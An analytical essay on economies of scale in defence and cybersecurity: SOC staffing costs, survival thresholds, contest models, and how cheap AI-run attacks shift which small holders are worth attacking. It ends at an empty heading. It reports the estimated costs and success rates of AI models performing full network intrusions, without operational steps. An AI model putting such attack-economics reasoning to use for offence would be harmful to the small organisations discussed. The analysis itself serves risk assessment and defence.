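# Economies of scale in defense and whether small holders of resources can stay independent

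## Why being small can make holdings hard to protect

Economies of scale in defense are the savings per unit that a defender gains by protecting more at once. They arise because part of the cost of security stays the same however little there is to guard. For example, a town needs a lookout awake all night whether its wall encloses a hundred houses or a thousand. Economists study the effect mostly in connection with war and the size of nations, but the same reasoning applies to firms and households. It bears on the old political question of whether the owner of something small can keep it without the help or permission of someone bigger. *National Borders, Conflict and Peace* (Spolaore 2009), a survey of the economics of borders, quotes Plato's view that a city's citizens "must be sufficient to defend themselves against the injustice of their neighbors".

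### A five-person firm and a large bank

A design firm of five people and the American bank JPMorganChase both keep money and customers' records on computers connected to the internet, where break-ins can happen at any hour. Each could therefore use a security operations center, a team that watches an organization's network for break-ins and responds to them. Zimmerman (2014) calculates the smallest team that can work around the clock in *Ten Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center*, a handbook from the American research non-profit MITRE. Keeping one analyst on duty at all times takes about five full-time employees, because a week has 168 hours, one person works about 40 of them, and somebody has to cover holidays and illness. Zimmerman considers one analyst too few, because a lone analyst has unsupervised access to sensitive systems, cannot safely leave the room and has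 nobody to check the work. Keeping two on duty takes about ten employees, twice as many as the design firm has.

The number has barely changed since. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), an annual survey by a security training institute, reports that ten was the most common answer when respondents were asked how many people a security operations center needs. Of the centers surveyed, 79% run around the clock. The most common size band was two to ten people, so some centers manage with fewer than ten.

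Expel's *How much does it cost to build and operate a 24×7 SOC?* estimates an analyst's salary at about $98,000 a year. Expel sells outsourced monitoring and has a reason to make the in-house option look expensive, but the figure is good enough for a comparison. The minimum team of ten analysts would cost $980,000 a year before any software. JPMorganChase's *Annual Report 2025* shows net revenue of $182.4 billion, so that team would cost the bank about five dollars for every million it takes in. A bank of that size needs far more than the minimum, and Crowley notes that teams at large multinationals run into the hundreds. But even a thousand analysts at the same salary would cost only about a twentieth of one percent of the bank's revenue. The design firm would have to hire two analysts for every person it employs, and if it takes in $1 million a year, their salaries would use up nearly all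 of it.

Firms like this do not try to build a dedicated security center. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), the handbook's successor, gives small businesses as its example of organizations with no standing ability to detect or respond to a break-in. Zimmerman would not advise them to build a center. In the 2014 handbook's scoring test, an organization gets up to seven points for its exposure (for a recent costly incident or sensitive data that belongs to others, for example) and multiplies them by the number of computers it has, in thousands. Below about 15, Zimmerman suggests looking for an alternative to a dedicated center. A hypothetical toy manufacturer with 2,000 computers scores 6, and a hypothetical government agency with 20,000 scores 80. Even with all seven points, an organization would need more than 2,000 computers to reach 15, and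 the design firm, with ten, would score only 0.07.

### The claim under test

The case suggests a general argument with three links:

1. Some of the cost of security does not shrink with the thing protected.
2. Large defenders, and small ones that pool their defense, therefore pay less for each unit they protect.
3. Small owners must therefore join a protector or lose what they have.

The staffing figures support the opening premise well for computer security, but the evidence for states is less direct. Spolaore observes that some costs of public services are the same however many people use them, and that states with smaller populations tend to spend a larger share of income on government. Military budgets alone are harder to interpret because some large countries defend smaller ones, so a small ally's low defense spending may mostly reflect who pays for its protection rather than how much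 that protection costs.

Fixed costs imply cheaper defense per unit for larger holders only if the remaining costs grow no faster than size. WA SOC's *Baseline for Security Operations*, written for public bodies in Western Australia, starts at two security analysts whatever the organization's size and adds one for every 1,000 to 2,000 staff. Under that rule, an agency of 10,000 people needs between seven and twelve analysts, or roughly one per thousand staff, while a body of 200 needs at least one per hundred. But the rule doesn't adjust for differences in threat, and a large holder may attract better attackers. It may also be harder to run, and Spolaore counts coordination and congestion among the disadvantages of size.

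The "must" in the conclusion is the weakest part of the argument. Many small businesses keep no watch at all and are still trading. They may be lucky, or they may not be worth an attacker's trouble, and the cost figures can't settle which. Larger organizations can be badly defended too. In *Buying down risk*, Herr, Morgus and colleagues (2022) count some large enterprises with thin profit margins among the organizations that cannot reach a mature standard of security, and they cite a 2019 US Senate report that found eight federal agencies seriously underinvesting. They argue that money alone does not solve the problem, because replacing old systems can be prohibitively complex and an organization has to know what to buy. So when a small holder suffers a loss, its size is only one of several possible explanations.

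### Fixed cost, survival threshold and minimum efficient scale

A small holder here is an owner whose resources are small compared with those of its likely attackers or protectors. A country of five million people is a small holder next to a great power, and so is a firm of two thousand employees next to a state's intelligence service.

The fixed cost of security is the spending needed for adequate protection, however little is being protected. Spending half that amount does not buy half the protection. Wendy Nather, a security specialist, coined the term "security poverty line" for the level below which an organization cannot afford effective security. Her *security poverty line and junk food* (2011) reports an informal survey which found that $2,000 would buy mostly the oldest and least effective tools: firewalls, antivirus software and a scanner to list faults that the buyer cannot afford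 to fix. It would not cover monitoring. Free software did not help much, because somebody has to know how to run it.

Nather's line is close to what economists would call a survival threshold, the smallest holding whose income can pay for its own adequate protection. The minimum efficient scale, the smallest size at which the cost of protection per unit stops falling noticeably, is usually larger. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the ten-person watch at $980,000 were adequate for a firm of any size, and a firm keeps ten cents of each dollar of revenue after its other costs. The survival threshold is then $9.8 million of revenue, where the watch costs everything the firm has left. The watch costs one cent per dollar of revenue at $98 million and a tenth of a cent at $980 million. Growing tenfold again would save less than another tenth of a cent, which few owners would notice. The minimum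 efficient scale therefore lies somewhere in the hundreds of millions, depending on how small a saving one still cares about. A firm with $50 million of revenue falls between the two, so it can protect itself but pays more for protection per dollar of revenue than a larger rival does.

The threshold depends on income as well as size. If the firm keeps only two cents of each dollar it takes in, the same watch puts the threshold at $49 million, so a fairly large business can fall below it. Firms with a few hundred to a couple of thousand employees are in the worst position, according to a passage reproduced in Schneier's *All Those Companies that Can't Afford Dedicated Security*, because they hold data that attackers want but cannot afford dedicated security staff. In a British survey cited by Herr and colleagues, 36% of small and medium-sized firms placed themselves below the line in 2019.

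### Losing the holding, losing control of it, or keeping both

"Lose what they have" can mean quite different things, and arguments about small owners often slide from one to another.

An owner can lose the holding itself. Thieves empty the design firm's bank account, or a neighbor annexes a small state's territory.

An owner can also keep the holding but lose autonomy, the power to decide how it is used. Nather saw a mild form of this among organizations below the poverty line. They depended heavily on outside suppliers, had less direct control over the security of the systems they used, and ceded decisions about risk that they ought to have made themselves. Zimmerman describes similar drawbacks in hiring an outside monitoring company. Its analysts may be good at their work, but they probably know little about the customer's business, respond more slowly and have less influence on its policies.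 The loss of autonomy can be very small, as when a firm lets its supplier choose when to install updates. But a state loses most of its autonomy, even if it keeps its land, when its protector (the state, firm, alliance or other body that supplies the protection) decides whom it may trade with and when it goes to war.

An owner can also keep both the holding and control of it by buying defense jointly with others. Five American universities did this when they founded OmniSOC, a round-the-clock cybersecurity watch hosted at Indiana University. The other founders were Northwestern, Purdue, Rutgers and the University of Nebraska-Lincoln, and members pay by subscription (Purdue University, 2018). According to EdScoop's *Big Ten universities team up for first-of-its-kind cybersecurity collaboration*, OmniSOC notifies the affected university when it detects a threat, and that university's own security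 team then takes over. The five universities share the expensive part, which is staffing the watch day and night, but each still decides how to respond to the threats it faces.

### Pooling protection without merging ownership

OmniSOC is an example of pooled protection, in which several owners share the cost of being defended. A commercial monitoring company is another, since its customers together pay for one set of analysts. A merger goes much further, because it leaves a single owner making every decision, including those about defense. Under OmniSOC, Purdue gains no say over what Rutgers teaches. Spolaore makes the same distinction for states, which can form a decentralized military alliance or join in a single political union. A union has what this report calls a heterogeneity cost, meaning that its members live under common decisions that do not match their own preferences. Pooling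 only defense avoids much of that cost, because the members need to agree about less.

Rich organizations also pool their defenses. In EDUCAUSE's *OmniSOC*, the founders recall that a 2016 newspaper report about big banks teaming up against cybercrime encouraged them to start. They reasoned that if fierce competitors could cooperate, so could universities. A big bank can easily afford ten salaries, so the banks probably teamed up more to learn about attacks from one another than to save money.

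But the OmniSOC model does not carry over easily to the design firm. It assumes that each member has a security team to act on alerts, and a firm of five has none. The firm can buy a more limited service from an outside provider. WA SOC says this typically starts at A$40,000 a year for an organization of 50 to 200 staff, or A$200 to A$800 a head. That buys about 200 hours of work a year: ten hours a month sorting through alerts and twenty hours a quarter improving the rules that generate them. This costs far less than ten employees but falls far short of round-the-clock monitoring. Anyone comparing the cost of standing alone with the cost of pooling has to check whether both buy the same protection.

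### Why the question matters for AI

Some people who think about the long-run effects of AI hope that today's distribution of influence will persist if everyone has AI loyal to them. Carlsmith describes a common version of this picture in the 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, in which each person's AI assistant earns money, fights and provides protection for that person, who then decides what to do with the proceeds. Each actor would keep roughly its present share of influence, meaning the fraction of all resources and power over the future that it controls, provided that it can copy whatever its rivals do to gain influence (Paul Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption"). A size advantage in defense would undermine this hope, because a small holder could copy a large rival's methods and still spend more per unit of defense. Carlsmith doubts the picture mainly because some values may be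 a handicap in competition, whatever the size of their holders. Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) addresses size more directly. Dai argues that companies stop growing partly because people with different aims are hard to coordinate, and that a company staffed entirely by AIs loyal to its chief executive would avoid most of that difficulty. Dai was writing about production, but if the point also holds for armies and security teams, AI could remove one of the main current limits on the advantage of large defenders.

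### The questions to answer

Someone who has to judge a particular case, whether it concerns a firm, a town, a small state or a person's share of a future economy, will need to answer these questions in order:

1. What does adequate protection cost at this holder's size, and how much of that cost is fixed?
2. Who would find the holding worth attacking, and at what price to themselves?
3. In the historical record, have small holders lost their independence when and where the argument predicts?
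4. Should the holder stand alone, join an alliance or merge with others?
5. What would stop a protector from taking over what it protects?
6. On what terms can the holder accept protection and keep both its holdings and its autonomy?
7. Does AI make adequate defense cheap enough for a small holder to provide its own?
8. Who supplies that AI, and could the holder manage if a supplier cut it off?
9. Can many independent shares of influence last once AI is everywhere?

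## Working out what protection costs at each size

The simplest description of a protection bill has two parts, one that stays the same whatever the size of the holding and one that grows in proportion to it. For a holder with assets worth A, the yearly cost is

C(A) = F + vA

where F is the fixed cost of security and v is the extra cost of protecting one more dollar for a year. The Western Australian staffing rule has this form, with its two starting analysts as the fixed part. The cost per dollar protected is F/A + v. The first term shrinks as the holding grows, and the second is the same for everyone.

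If the holdings earn a yearly return of r, the owner can pay for its own protection only when rA is at least F + vA. The smallest holding that passes this test is the survival threshold:

A* = F/(r − v)

### A running example

If F is $1 million a year, v is 0.5% and r is 5%, the threshold is $1 million divided by 0.045, or about $22 million. These inputs are round numbers for illustration, though F is close to the $980,000 that a minimum team of ten security analysts would cost.

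A holder with $5 million would have to pay $1,025,000 a year for protection, or 20.5% of everything it owns, while its assets earn only $250,000. If it paid anyway, it would run out of money in the sixth year.

If twenty such holders share one defense, together they own $100 million and pay $1.5 million. Each pays $75,000, or 1.5% of its assets, which is the same rate a single owner of $100 million pays. The saving comes from spreading F over more assets, so it doesn't depend on who owns them. With only five members, each would pay 4.5% and keep 0.5%, which is barely enough to survive.

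| Holdings | Fixed cost as a share of holdings | Total cost of protection | Return left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 20% | 20.5% | −15.5% |
| $22.2 million | 4.5% | 5% | 0% |
| $50 million | 2% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| $100 million | 1% | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| $1 billion | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.4% |

The pool's figures assume that its members can agree at no cost and that one payment of F protects twenty separate holdings as well as it protects one. The first assumption doesn't have to hold exactly, because the twenty members could together spend up to another $3.5 million a year on meetings, lawyers and disputes before the pool's costs exceeded its income. The second is roughly true of a team watching computer networks, but a guard at one holding's gate doesn't protect the other nineteen.

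An owner who also needs 2% of the holdings each year to live on has only 3% left for protection, which raises the threshold from $22 million to $40 million. If v is as high as r, no holding is large enough, so growth or pooling won't help.

In a real case, someone can estimate F from two price quotes, one for protecting the present holdings and one for protecting twice as much. F is twice the first quote minus the second. In the example, protecting $50 million costs $1.25 million and protecting $100 million costs $1.5 million, so F is $2.5 million minus $1.5 million, or $1 million.

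### Above the threshold, a slower squeeze

A holder can pass the survival test, have nothing taken from it, and still shrink relative to larger holders. With the same numbers, an owner of $50 million keeps 2.5% a year after paying for protection, and an owner of $1 billion keeps 4.4%. If both reinvest everything at those rates for 30 years, the smaller grows to about $105 million and the larger to about $3.6 billion. The smaller starts at 5% of the larger one's size and ends at 2.9%, so its relative size falls by about 42%.

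That calculation holds both rates fixed, which implies that F rises by roughly 2.5% a year. If F instead stays at $1 million for all 30 years, the smaller owner partly outgrows it and the fall is about 31%.

### Defense that is good enough and defense that must keep pace

Some protection has to meet an absolute requirement. A lock that resists every tool a burglar can carry is good enough against any burglar, however rich. In such cases, F depends on how advanced burglary is, not on how wealthy anyone is.

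Other protection has a matching requirement, meaning it must keep pace with what the attacker spends. An army with twenty tanks, for example, may be plenty against a neighbor with ten but useless against one with a thousand.

Economists describe this second situation with a contest model, in which each side's share of a disputed resource depends on how much it spends on force relative to its rivals. Spolaore's version has three equal populations, each of which disputes some land with the other two. Each pair divides its disputed land in proportion to their weapons, so a population with twice its neighbor's weapons gets two-thirds. In equilibrium, every population spends half its output on weapons, and the borders end up where they would have been if nobody had any. All three could consume twice as much if they could trust one another to disarm.

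Spolaore's populations are the same size, but the division rule would put a smaller one at a large disadvantage. Suppose an owner of $1 billion spends 1% of its holdings, or $10 million a year, on force. An owner of $50 million spending the same 1% would get less than 5% of whatever the two dispute. To get half, it would have to spend $10 million too, which is a fifth of its holdings each year.

If F in the running example is always 0.1% of the billion-dollar owner's holdings, it starts at $1 million and grows as that owner does. Over 30 years, the $50 million owner's relative size then falls by about 55%. Soon afterwards, the smaller owner drops below the survival threshold, which has been rising, and has nothing left by year 54. If F stayed at $1 million, the same owner would keep growing indefinitely.

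The fixed cost therefore depends on the size of rivals only when the requirement is a matching one. A pool facing an absolute requirement needs only enough members to cover F comfortably, but under a matching requirement it has to be large compared with the attacker. Twenty holders of $5 million each have $100 million together, a tenth of what a $1 billion rival has.

Most threats mix absolute and matching requirements. In computer security, experts interviewed for Axios's *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* thought many firms could defend themselves adequately by doing the basics well, which is close to an absolute requirement. But a state intelligence service that wants a particular firm's secrets can keep spending until it gets in, so defending against it is closer to a matching requirement.

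### What firms of different sizes do

Britain has a good survey of security by firm size, the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned with the Home Office. Interviews ran from August to December 2025 and used random sampling. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* explains that the aim was to represent businesses of all sizes, because small businesses are the overwhelming majority and other surveys often miss them.

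Among micro businesses (those with fewer than ten employees), 21% have a formal plan for responding to a security incident, compared with 57% of medium businesses and 76% of large ones. Fewer businesses review the risks from their immediate suppliers, but the share also rises with size, from 12% of micro businesses to 22% of small, 30% of medium and 48% of large ones. These figures show how many firms have each practice, not what it costs them, so they support the cost function only indirectly.

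An incident plan is mostly a fixed cost, because somebody has to write it once whether it covers five computers or five thousand. Malware protection is closer to a cost per computer. Among all businesses, 81% keep their malware protection up to date, but only 25% have an incident plan. Small firms seem to buy protection priced per computer and skip protection that costs about the same at any size. Complexity may also explain part of the gap, as DSIT suggests for supplier reviews, because a large firm has more suppliers to worry about.

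Many small firms already pool. The share of micro businesses with an outside security provider rose from 39% to 44% in a year.

The same survey also gives a reason not to set F too high. Among businesses that noticed a breach or attack, the median cost of the most disruptive one was £0. Even the 95th percentile was £4,000 for micro and small businesses. Firms can report only what they detect, and a survey of this kind is poor at measuring rare disasters. Still, a café that faces losses on this scale doesn't need a million-dollar defense, and its real survival threshold may be low enough that almost any café meets it.

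The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* found that small organizations by revenue were twice as likely as large ones to report insufficient resilience to attack, and 46% of them lacked security skills, against 29% of large ones. Of employers with more than 100,000 staff, 70% had increased their focus on threat intelligence in response to geopolitical tension, compared with 30% of those with 1,000 staff or fewer. The report surveyed 804 business leaders in 92 countries, including 316 chief information security officers, according to BusinessGhana's *Cyber Enabled Fraud Is Now One of the Most Pervasive Global Threats*.

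These are leaders' opinions of their own organizations, and "small" here includes firms that DSIT would count as large. The type of organization also matters. Leaders reported insufficient resilience at 37% of non-governmental organizations and 11% of private-sector ones, a bigger gap than the one between small and large organizations.

### The security poverty line

Wendy Nather's security poverty line is a useful correction to the survival threshold, because lack of money is only one of four ways to fall below the line. The others Nather identified are lack of expertise, capability and influence, as Levy explains in *The Cybersecurity Poverty Line*, a post for the security company Sophos.

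Expertise fits the cost function fairly well. An organization needs at least one person who knows what to buy and how to run it, and that person's salary is a fixed cost. Levy estimates that the world has about 359 million businesses and that under 35,000 of them, or roughly one in 10,000, have a chief information security officer.

Capability is harder to express in money. Nather's example is an organization that does not run its own network and so cannot secure it, however much it spends. This may be true of a tenant in a shared office. Influence is the ability to get suppliers, partners or one's own executives to change what they do. A large bank can tell a software supplier to fix a fault or lose the contract, but a five-person firm usually can't. Neither F nor v includes this advantage of size, so the formula probably understates how much small holders lose by being small.

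But Levy also argues that a firm's size doesn't determine which side of the line it falls on. Some global enterprises with tens of thousands of employees are below it, often because they bought other companies faster than they could secure them, and some 200-person manufacturers are above it because they made careful decisions. Sophos sells security to organizations of every size, so it has a reason to describe the problem as universal. The claim is still plausible, and it means that the cost calculation is only the first check when judging a particular firm.

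### Why military budgets hide the effect

Smaller states tend to spend a larger share of income on government as a whole, but military budgets are a poor test of whether the same is true of defense. Larger allies help protect small states, so small states' budgets understate what their defense costs. Spolaore adds that a leading position can bring large powers economic and political benefits. Part of their military spending may go toward those benefits rather than safety, in which case their budgets overstate what their defense costs. Comparing military budgets by country size will therefore tend to understate the economies of scale.

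Spolaore notes that the gains from attacking a country may rise with its size, for instance with its stock of capital, which would work against large states. A rich country would then need more protection per dollar than a poor one, and v would differ between them.

### Private security firms

If the unit cost of protection kept falling as a firm grew, one firm should end up selling all of it. The philosopher Robert Nozick expected this of private protection agencies in a society without a state. *Do Economies of Scale Exist in Private Protection?* (Meehan 2017) looks for signs of this among modern private security firms. Meehan reasoned that if Nozick was right, lightly regulated markets should have a few large firms and heavily regulated ones should have many small firms. Instead, markets with stricter regulation had fewer and larger firms.

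This is weaker evidence against economies of scale than it looks, because regulation is itself a fixed cost. A company license or a compliance officer costs a firm with ten guards about as much as it costs a firm with a thousand, so strict rules can drive out small firms regardless of how the cost of guarding changes with size. In *Law in Action in the Private Security Industry* (2017), Scheerlinck, Buts and colleagues found hints of the same pattern in Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany, and concluded that intense regulation burdens small newcomers more than large incumbents.

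Licensing may well have this effect in any trade. *The Industry Costs and Benefits of Occupational Licensing* (2026), which covers 38 occupations and 15 million American establishments, links licensing to fewer establishments with more employees in each. But *Occupational Licensing Effects on Firm Entry and Employment* (2020) compares firms on either side of state borders and finds that they average about 2.3 fewer employees on the side where licensing is more expensive. The direction of the effect is therefore unsettled, and firms may also influence licensing. Meehan and Benson (2015), in *The Occupations of Regulators Influence Occupational Regulation*, found stricter entry rules in American states where people working in the security industry control licensing, so established firms may be writing the rules that keep others out. Because the effects of regulation are so hard to separate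 from firm size, we can't tell from firm sizes whether guarding has economies of scale.

The number of firms is better evidence. According to Vertical IQ's *Security Guards and Patrol Services*, about 7,700 American firms share a market of $43.7 billion. The top 50 take 58% of the revenue, which leaves the rest with an average of about $2.4 million each. There were about 8,000 firms in 2016, and three leading firms already held about 44% of the outsourced market that year, according to Security Magazine. The large firms clearly have some advantage, but thousands of small ones are still in business, so the minimum efficient scale for a company that sells guards can't be very high.

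Small customers pay more for protection than large ones, relative to the value of what they protect. Vertical IQ cites a price of about $250,000 a year for one continuously staffed post. That is 5% of the value of a $5 million warehouse, which is the whole return in the running example, but only 0.25% of the value of a $100 million site. Meehan asked whether large sellers of protection have an advantage over small ones, but the small holder's problem is as a buyer, and it remains even if 7,700 firms compete to supply the guard. These firms also work under the protection of police and courts and don't have to fight one another, so their number doesn't show how many armies a region could support.

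### What limits the advantage of size

A large owner may also save less than the formula implies if the property is spread out. An owner with ten $5 million warehouses in ten towns needs ten guard posts and pays 5% on each, just as ten separate owners would. For this kind of protection, A should be the value that one post can cover, not the owner's total wealth. A larger area is cheaper to guard per acre only when it is compact. A square field with four times the area needs only twice the fence, but the guards have farther to go to reach an intruder.

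Coordination adds to the cost of a large security operation, which needs managers and reports for them to read. *Policing and Economic Calculation* (Fegley, 2025) applies an old argument about planned economies to police bureaucracy. Without market prices, an administrator has no good way to compare the value of an hour of patrol in one district with its value in another. Any tax-funded force has this problem, whatever its size, but it is probably worse for a chief responsible for a hundred districts than for one who walks around a single town.

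A third term in the cost function can represent all this:

C(A) = F + vA + kA²

The cost per dollar is now F/A + v + kA, which falls as A grows to √(F/k) and then rises. Suppose, again for illustration, that each extra $1 billion of holdings adds 0.1 percentage points to the cost per dollar. The cheapest size per dollar is then $1 billion, where protection costs 0.7%. An owner of $10 billion pays 1.51%, the same rate as an owner or pool with $100 million.

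The size at which unit costs start to rise in practice is disputed. In a post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan discusses David Friedman's guess that a society with private protection would have closer to 10,000 agencies than three. Friedman reasons from present-day police forces that an agency serving a million people is already far above the best size. One of Caplan's students objected that states would hardly have lasted for thousands of years if economies of scale were so weak. Caplan answers that early economies were so small that a locality had room for only one defense firm, which then became a government. On this view, the number of protectors depends on how large the minimum efficient scale is relative to the whole market, so a scale that once produced a monopoly could leave room for many protectors in a richer economy. However, police forces are a doubtful guide to armies.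 A police force mostly faces criminals much weaker than itself, so it can stop growing once it is good enough, while an army with a larger rival may have to keep growing even after its unit costs start to rise.

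## Working out when a small holder is worth attacking

A holder that cannot afford adequate protection loses something only if somebody attacks it, and attacking costs money too. Many small firms may get by with little protection because robbing them would cost more than it would bring in.

Herley (2016) argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that if the internet had two billion users and two million criminals, users would outnumber criminals a thousand to one, so most users couldn't have a determined attacker of their own. Criminals who want money have to choose their targets, and it makes sense for them to skip anyone who would cost more to rob than the robbery would yield.

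### The attacker's profit condition

An attempt is worth making when

pL > k

where p is the chance that it succeeds, L is the loot and k is the cost of the attempt. (This k is unrelated to the coordination term in the defender's cost function.) The smallest loot worth an attempt is therefore k/p. If an attempt costs $10,000 and works one time in ten, the loot has to exceed $100,000.

L is what the attacker ends up with, which may be far less than the owner loses. Herley also insists that k include the cost of finding a victim and turning access into money.

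Attackers have fixed costs too. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) values an attack at the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of preparing it. Preparing an attack on a program with 10,000 users costs less than preparing one on a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so criminals have mostly left software with few users alone. They have also had to choose between a generic attack on millions of people and a carefully researched attack on one bank. Small holders rarely faced researched attacks, because the research took hours of human work.

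The profit condition only describes attackers who want money. It fits small firms well. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found a financial motive in 100% of breaches at organizations with fewer than 1,000 employees. Espionage was a motive in 33% of breaches in public administration and 71% at utilities. For a spy or an army, L has to include the target's strategic value, which may have little to do with its market price.

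### A hundredfold fall in the cost of an attempt

*A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a July bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, estimates the cost of having an AI model carry out a complete attack on a computer network. It assumes the attack uses about 100 million tokens, the units in which AI companies bill for text. The table adds the smallest loot that would repay the cost of an attempt at two different probabilities of success.

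| Model used | Cost per attempt | Smallest loot if p = 10% | Smallest loot if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | $5,000–$10,000 | $50,000–$100,000 | $500,000–$1 million |
| Other frontier models | $1,000–$2,000 | $10,000–$20,000 | $100,000–$200,000 |
| Cheap models | $50–$100 | $500–$1,000 | $5,000–$10,000 |

At p = 10%, the smallest target worth attacking falls from about $100,000 of loot to about $1,000. This assumes that p is the same for every model, which is a simplification. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, then one of the two strongest models, ever completed it. GPT-5.5 is among the models that cost a fifth as much, so the evidence for a fivefold fall is fairly good, but the hundredfold fall is less certain. If a cheap model succeeds 1% of the time where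 Mythos Preview succeeds 10%, the smallest worthwhile loot falls only to $10,000. Small targets may also be easier to attack than the test network, which would lower that figure.

The prices cover only the use of the model. If collecting and laundering the money costs another $5,000 for each success, the smallest worthwhile loot falls from $105,000 to $6,000, and most of the remaining $6,000 is the cost of cashing out.

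Real ransomware payments, which criminals demand after locking or stealing a victim's data, provide a rough check. Verizon found that 69% of victims did not pay and that the median payment was $139,875. If one attempt in ten gets in and 31% of those victims pay the median, an attempt yields about $4,300. That is less than the price of Mythos Preview but at least twice the price of any other frontier model. *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey by the security company Sophos, found that 48% of victims with encrypted data paid, which would raise the yield to about $6,700. The average yield is probably higher than either figure, because a few very large ransoms raise the average payment above the median.

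Carlini and colleagues expect AI to raise L as well, by basing each demand on what that particular victim would pay to avoid. They don't think unreliable models would hold criminals back much, since a model that fails in an extra tenth of attempts reduces the attacker's takings by only a tenth. In 2025 they still considered some of these attacks too expensive to use widely.

Cheaper attempts matter most to holders who were once too small to be worth attacking. In the running example, an owner needs about $22 million to pay for its own protection. Suppose an attacker can turn 1% of a holding into loot and succeeds one time in ten. If an attempt costs $10,000, only owners with at least $10 million are worth attacking, and those with less than $22 million can't pay for their own defense. If an attempt costs $100, this vulnerable range starts at $100,000 instead of $10 million.

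Most owners in the wider range only need to push p below k/L, which doesn't take the million-dollar defense in the example. An owner of $500,000 would yield $5,000 of loot, too little to repay a $10,000 attempt even if it were certain to succeed. If an attempt costs $100, the same owner has to keep the attacker's chance of success below 2%. It then has to buy some protection, which it didn't need against the $10,000 attempt, though basic precautions may be enough.

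### Who gets attacked, by size

Verizon examined more than 31,000 incidents from the year to October 2025, where an incident is any event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information. Organizations with fewer than 1,000 employees had 7,256 of these incidents. Of those, 7,152 were breaches, meaning that somebody confirmed that data reached an unauthorized party. About 96% of the ransomware victims whose size Verizon knew also had fewer than 1,000 employees.

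Small firms can suffer most ransomware attacks even if criminals don't prefer them, because nearly all firms are small. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency sponsored, cites an official estimate that 99.9% of American businesses are small. If the other 0.1% suffer 4% of the ransomware attacks, a large firm's risk is about forty times a small firm's. The sources for the two percentages define "small" differently, so the multiple is very rough.

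Cyentia Institute also compares each revenue band's incidents with the number of firms in it. The ratio is 0.53 for firms with revenue under $10 million and 620 for firms above $100 billion, so the largest firms have nearly 1,200 times as many incidents per firm. But each also has at least 10,000 times the revenue of a firm in the bottom band, so the small firms have at least eight times as many incidents per dollar of revenue.

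The losses also weigh more heavily on small firms. The median recorded loss was $357,000 for firms with revenue under $100 million and $2.2 million for firms above $10 billion. Those losses would equal 7% of annual revenue for a firm with $5 million in revenue, but at most about 0.02% for a firm above $10 billion. Cyentia Institute draws these figures from public records such as lawsuits and company filings, which miss most of the minor incidents that bring the median loss in the British survey down to zero.

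The gap between large and small firms in the yearly chance of a security incident was closing before AI could run attacks. Around 2009, the ratio between the top and bottom size bands was about 15,000 to one. Since 2008, the chance has more than doubled for firms under $100 million and fallen by a third or a half for firms above $100 billion (the Cyentia Institute study gives both figures). The institute can only guess at the reasons, which may include criminals attacking easy targets in bulk and large firms spending more on security.

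In Britain, the difference by size is much smaller. DSIT found that 42% of micro businesses noticed a breach or attack within a year, compared with 46% of small, 65% of medium and 69% of large ones. For attacks that count as crimes, the shares were 17%, 24%, 41% and 48%. Most incidents in both categories are fraudulent messages, which criminals can send to everyone at almost no extra cost. Only 3% of businesses suffered any other kind of cyber crime.

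Verizon's data include an attack only if it succeeds, someone detects it and a Verizon contributor hears about it. Large firms have staff who notice attacks, so they may look more at risk than they are. Survey results depend on who answers and what the survey counts. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *2025 Business Impact Report* (2025) found that more than 80% of 662 American small businesses had suffered a cybercrime, several times DSIT's rate. Verizon's data also end before the release of the models that Aldasoro and colleagues priced, so the data can't show whether cheap AI attacks have changed who gets hit.

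Ransomware criminals often don't pick victims by size. Verizon describes many of their attacks as opportunistic, with victims chosen more for their leaked passwords or out-of-date equipment than for their revenue. In terms of the profit condition, these attackers look for a high p and accept whatever L they find. Sophos found that 34% of organizations with 100 to 250 employees stopped an attack before encryption or extortion, compared with 46% of those with 3,001 to 5,000, so p is only modestly higher against smaller organizations.

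Medium-sized holders may be the most attractive targets. *Cyberattacks and Firm Size* (2025), from the US government's Office of Financial Research, found that preparedness dips in the middle of the revenue range in most sectors, especially finance. Firms in that range have more to steal than small firms and weaker defenses than large ones.

### Having little that a thief can use

Some holdings lose most of their value when someone seizes them. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, and Herley reports that stolen bank credentials therefore sell for fractions of a penny on the dollar. A consulting firm is hard to steal because most of its value lies in people who can leave. If an attacker can get only 0.1% of a holding's value instead of 1%, the smallest holding worth spending $100 to attack, with a 10% chance of success, rises from $100,000 to $1 million.

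An owner of any size can use this kind of protection. Backups, for example, reduce what a criminal can charge for unlocking data, and a five-person firm can keep them as well as a bank can. Reversible payments depend on a banking system, so a small holder who uses them relies on a larger institution. Neither helps much with secrets, which keep their value when copied, or against an attacker who just wants to destroy something.

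### Hiding among similar targets

Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that an attacker who works victim by victim needs wealth to be visible and concentrated in few hands. In his example, one target in 10,000 is profitable and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts to break even. The attacker must therefore find an outward sign that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. By comparison, a positive mammogram, after decades of medical research, is only about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it.

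Hiding doesn't require scale, and an obscure firm that resembles thousands of others can hide better than a famous bank. But hiding works less well as attempts get cheaper. If an attempt costs a hundredth as much, one success in 2,000 is enough to make attacking worthwhile, and attackers can choose targets by a sign that is only five times as common among profitable targets as among others. Researching each victim also becomes affordable. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) points out that knowing a dog's name may occasionally open a bank account, but that learning a million dogs' names would cost far more than they are worth. An AI model that could find the names cheaply enough would make this attack worthwhile.

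### Detection and punishment

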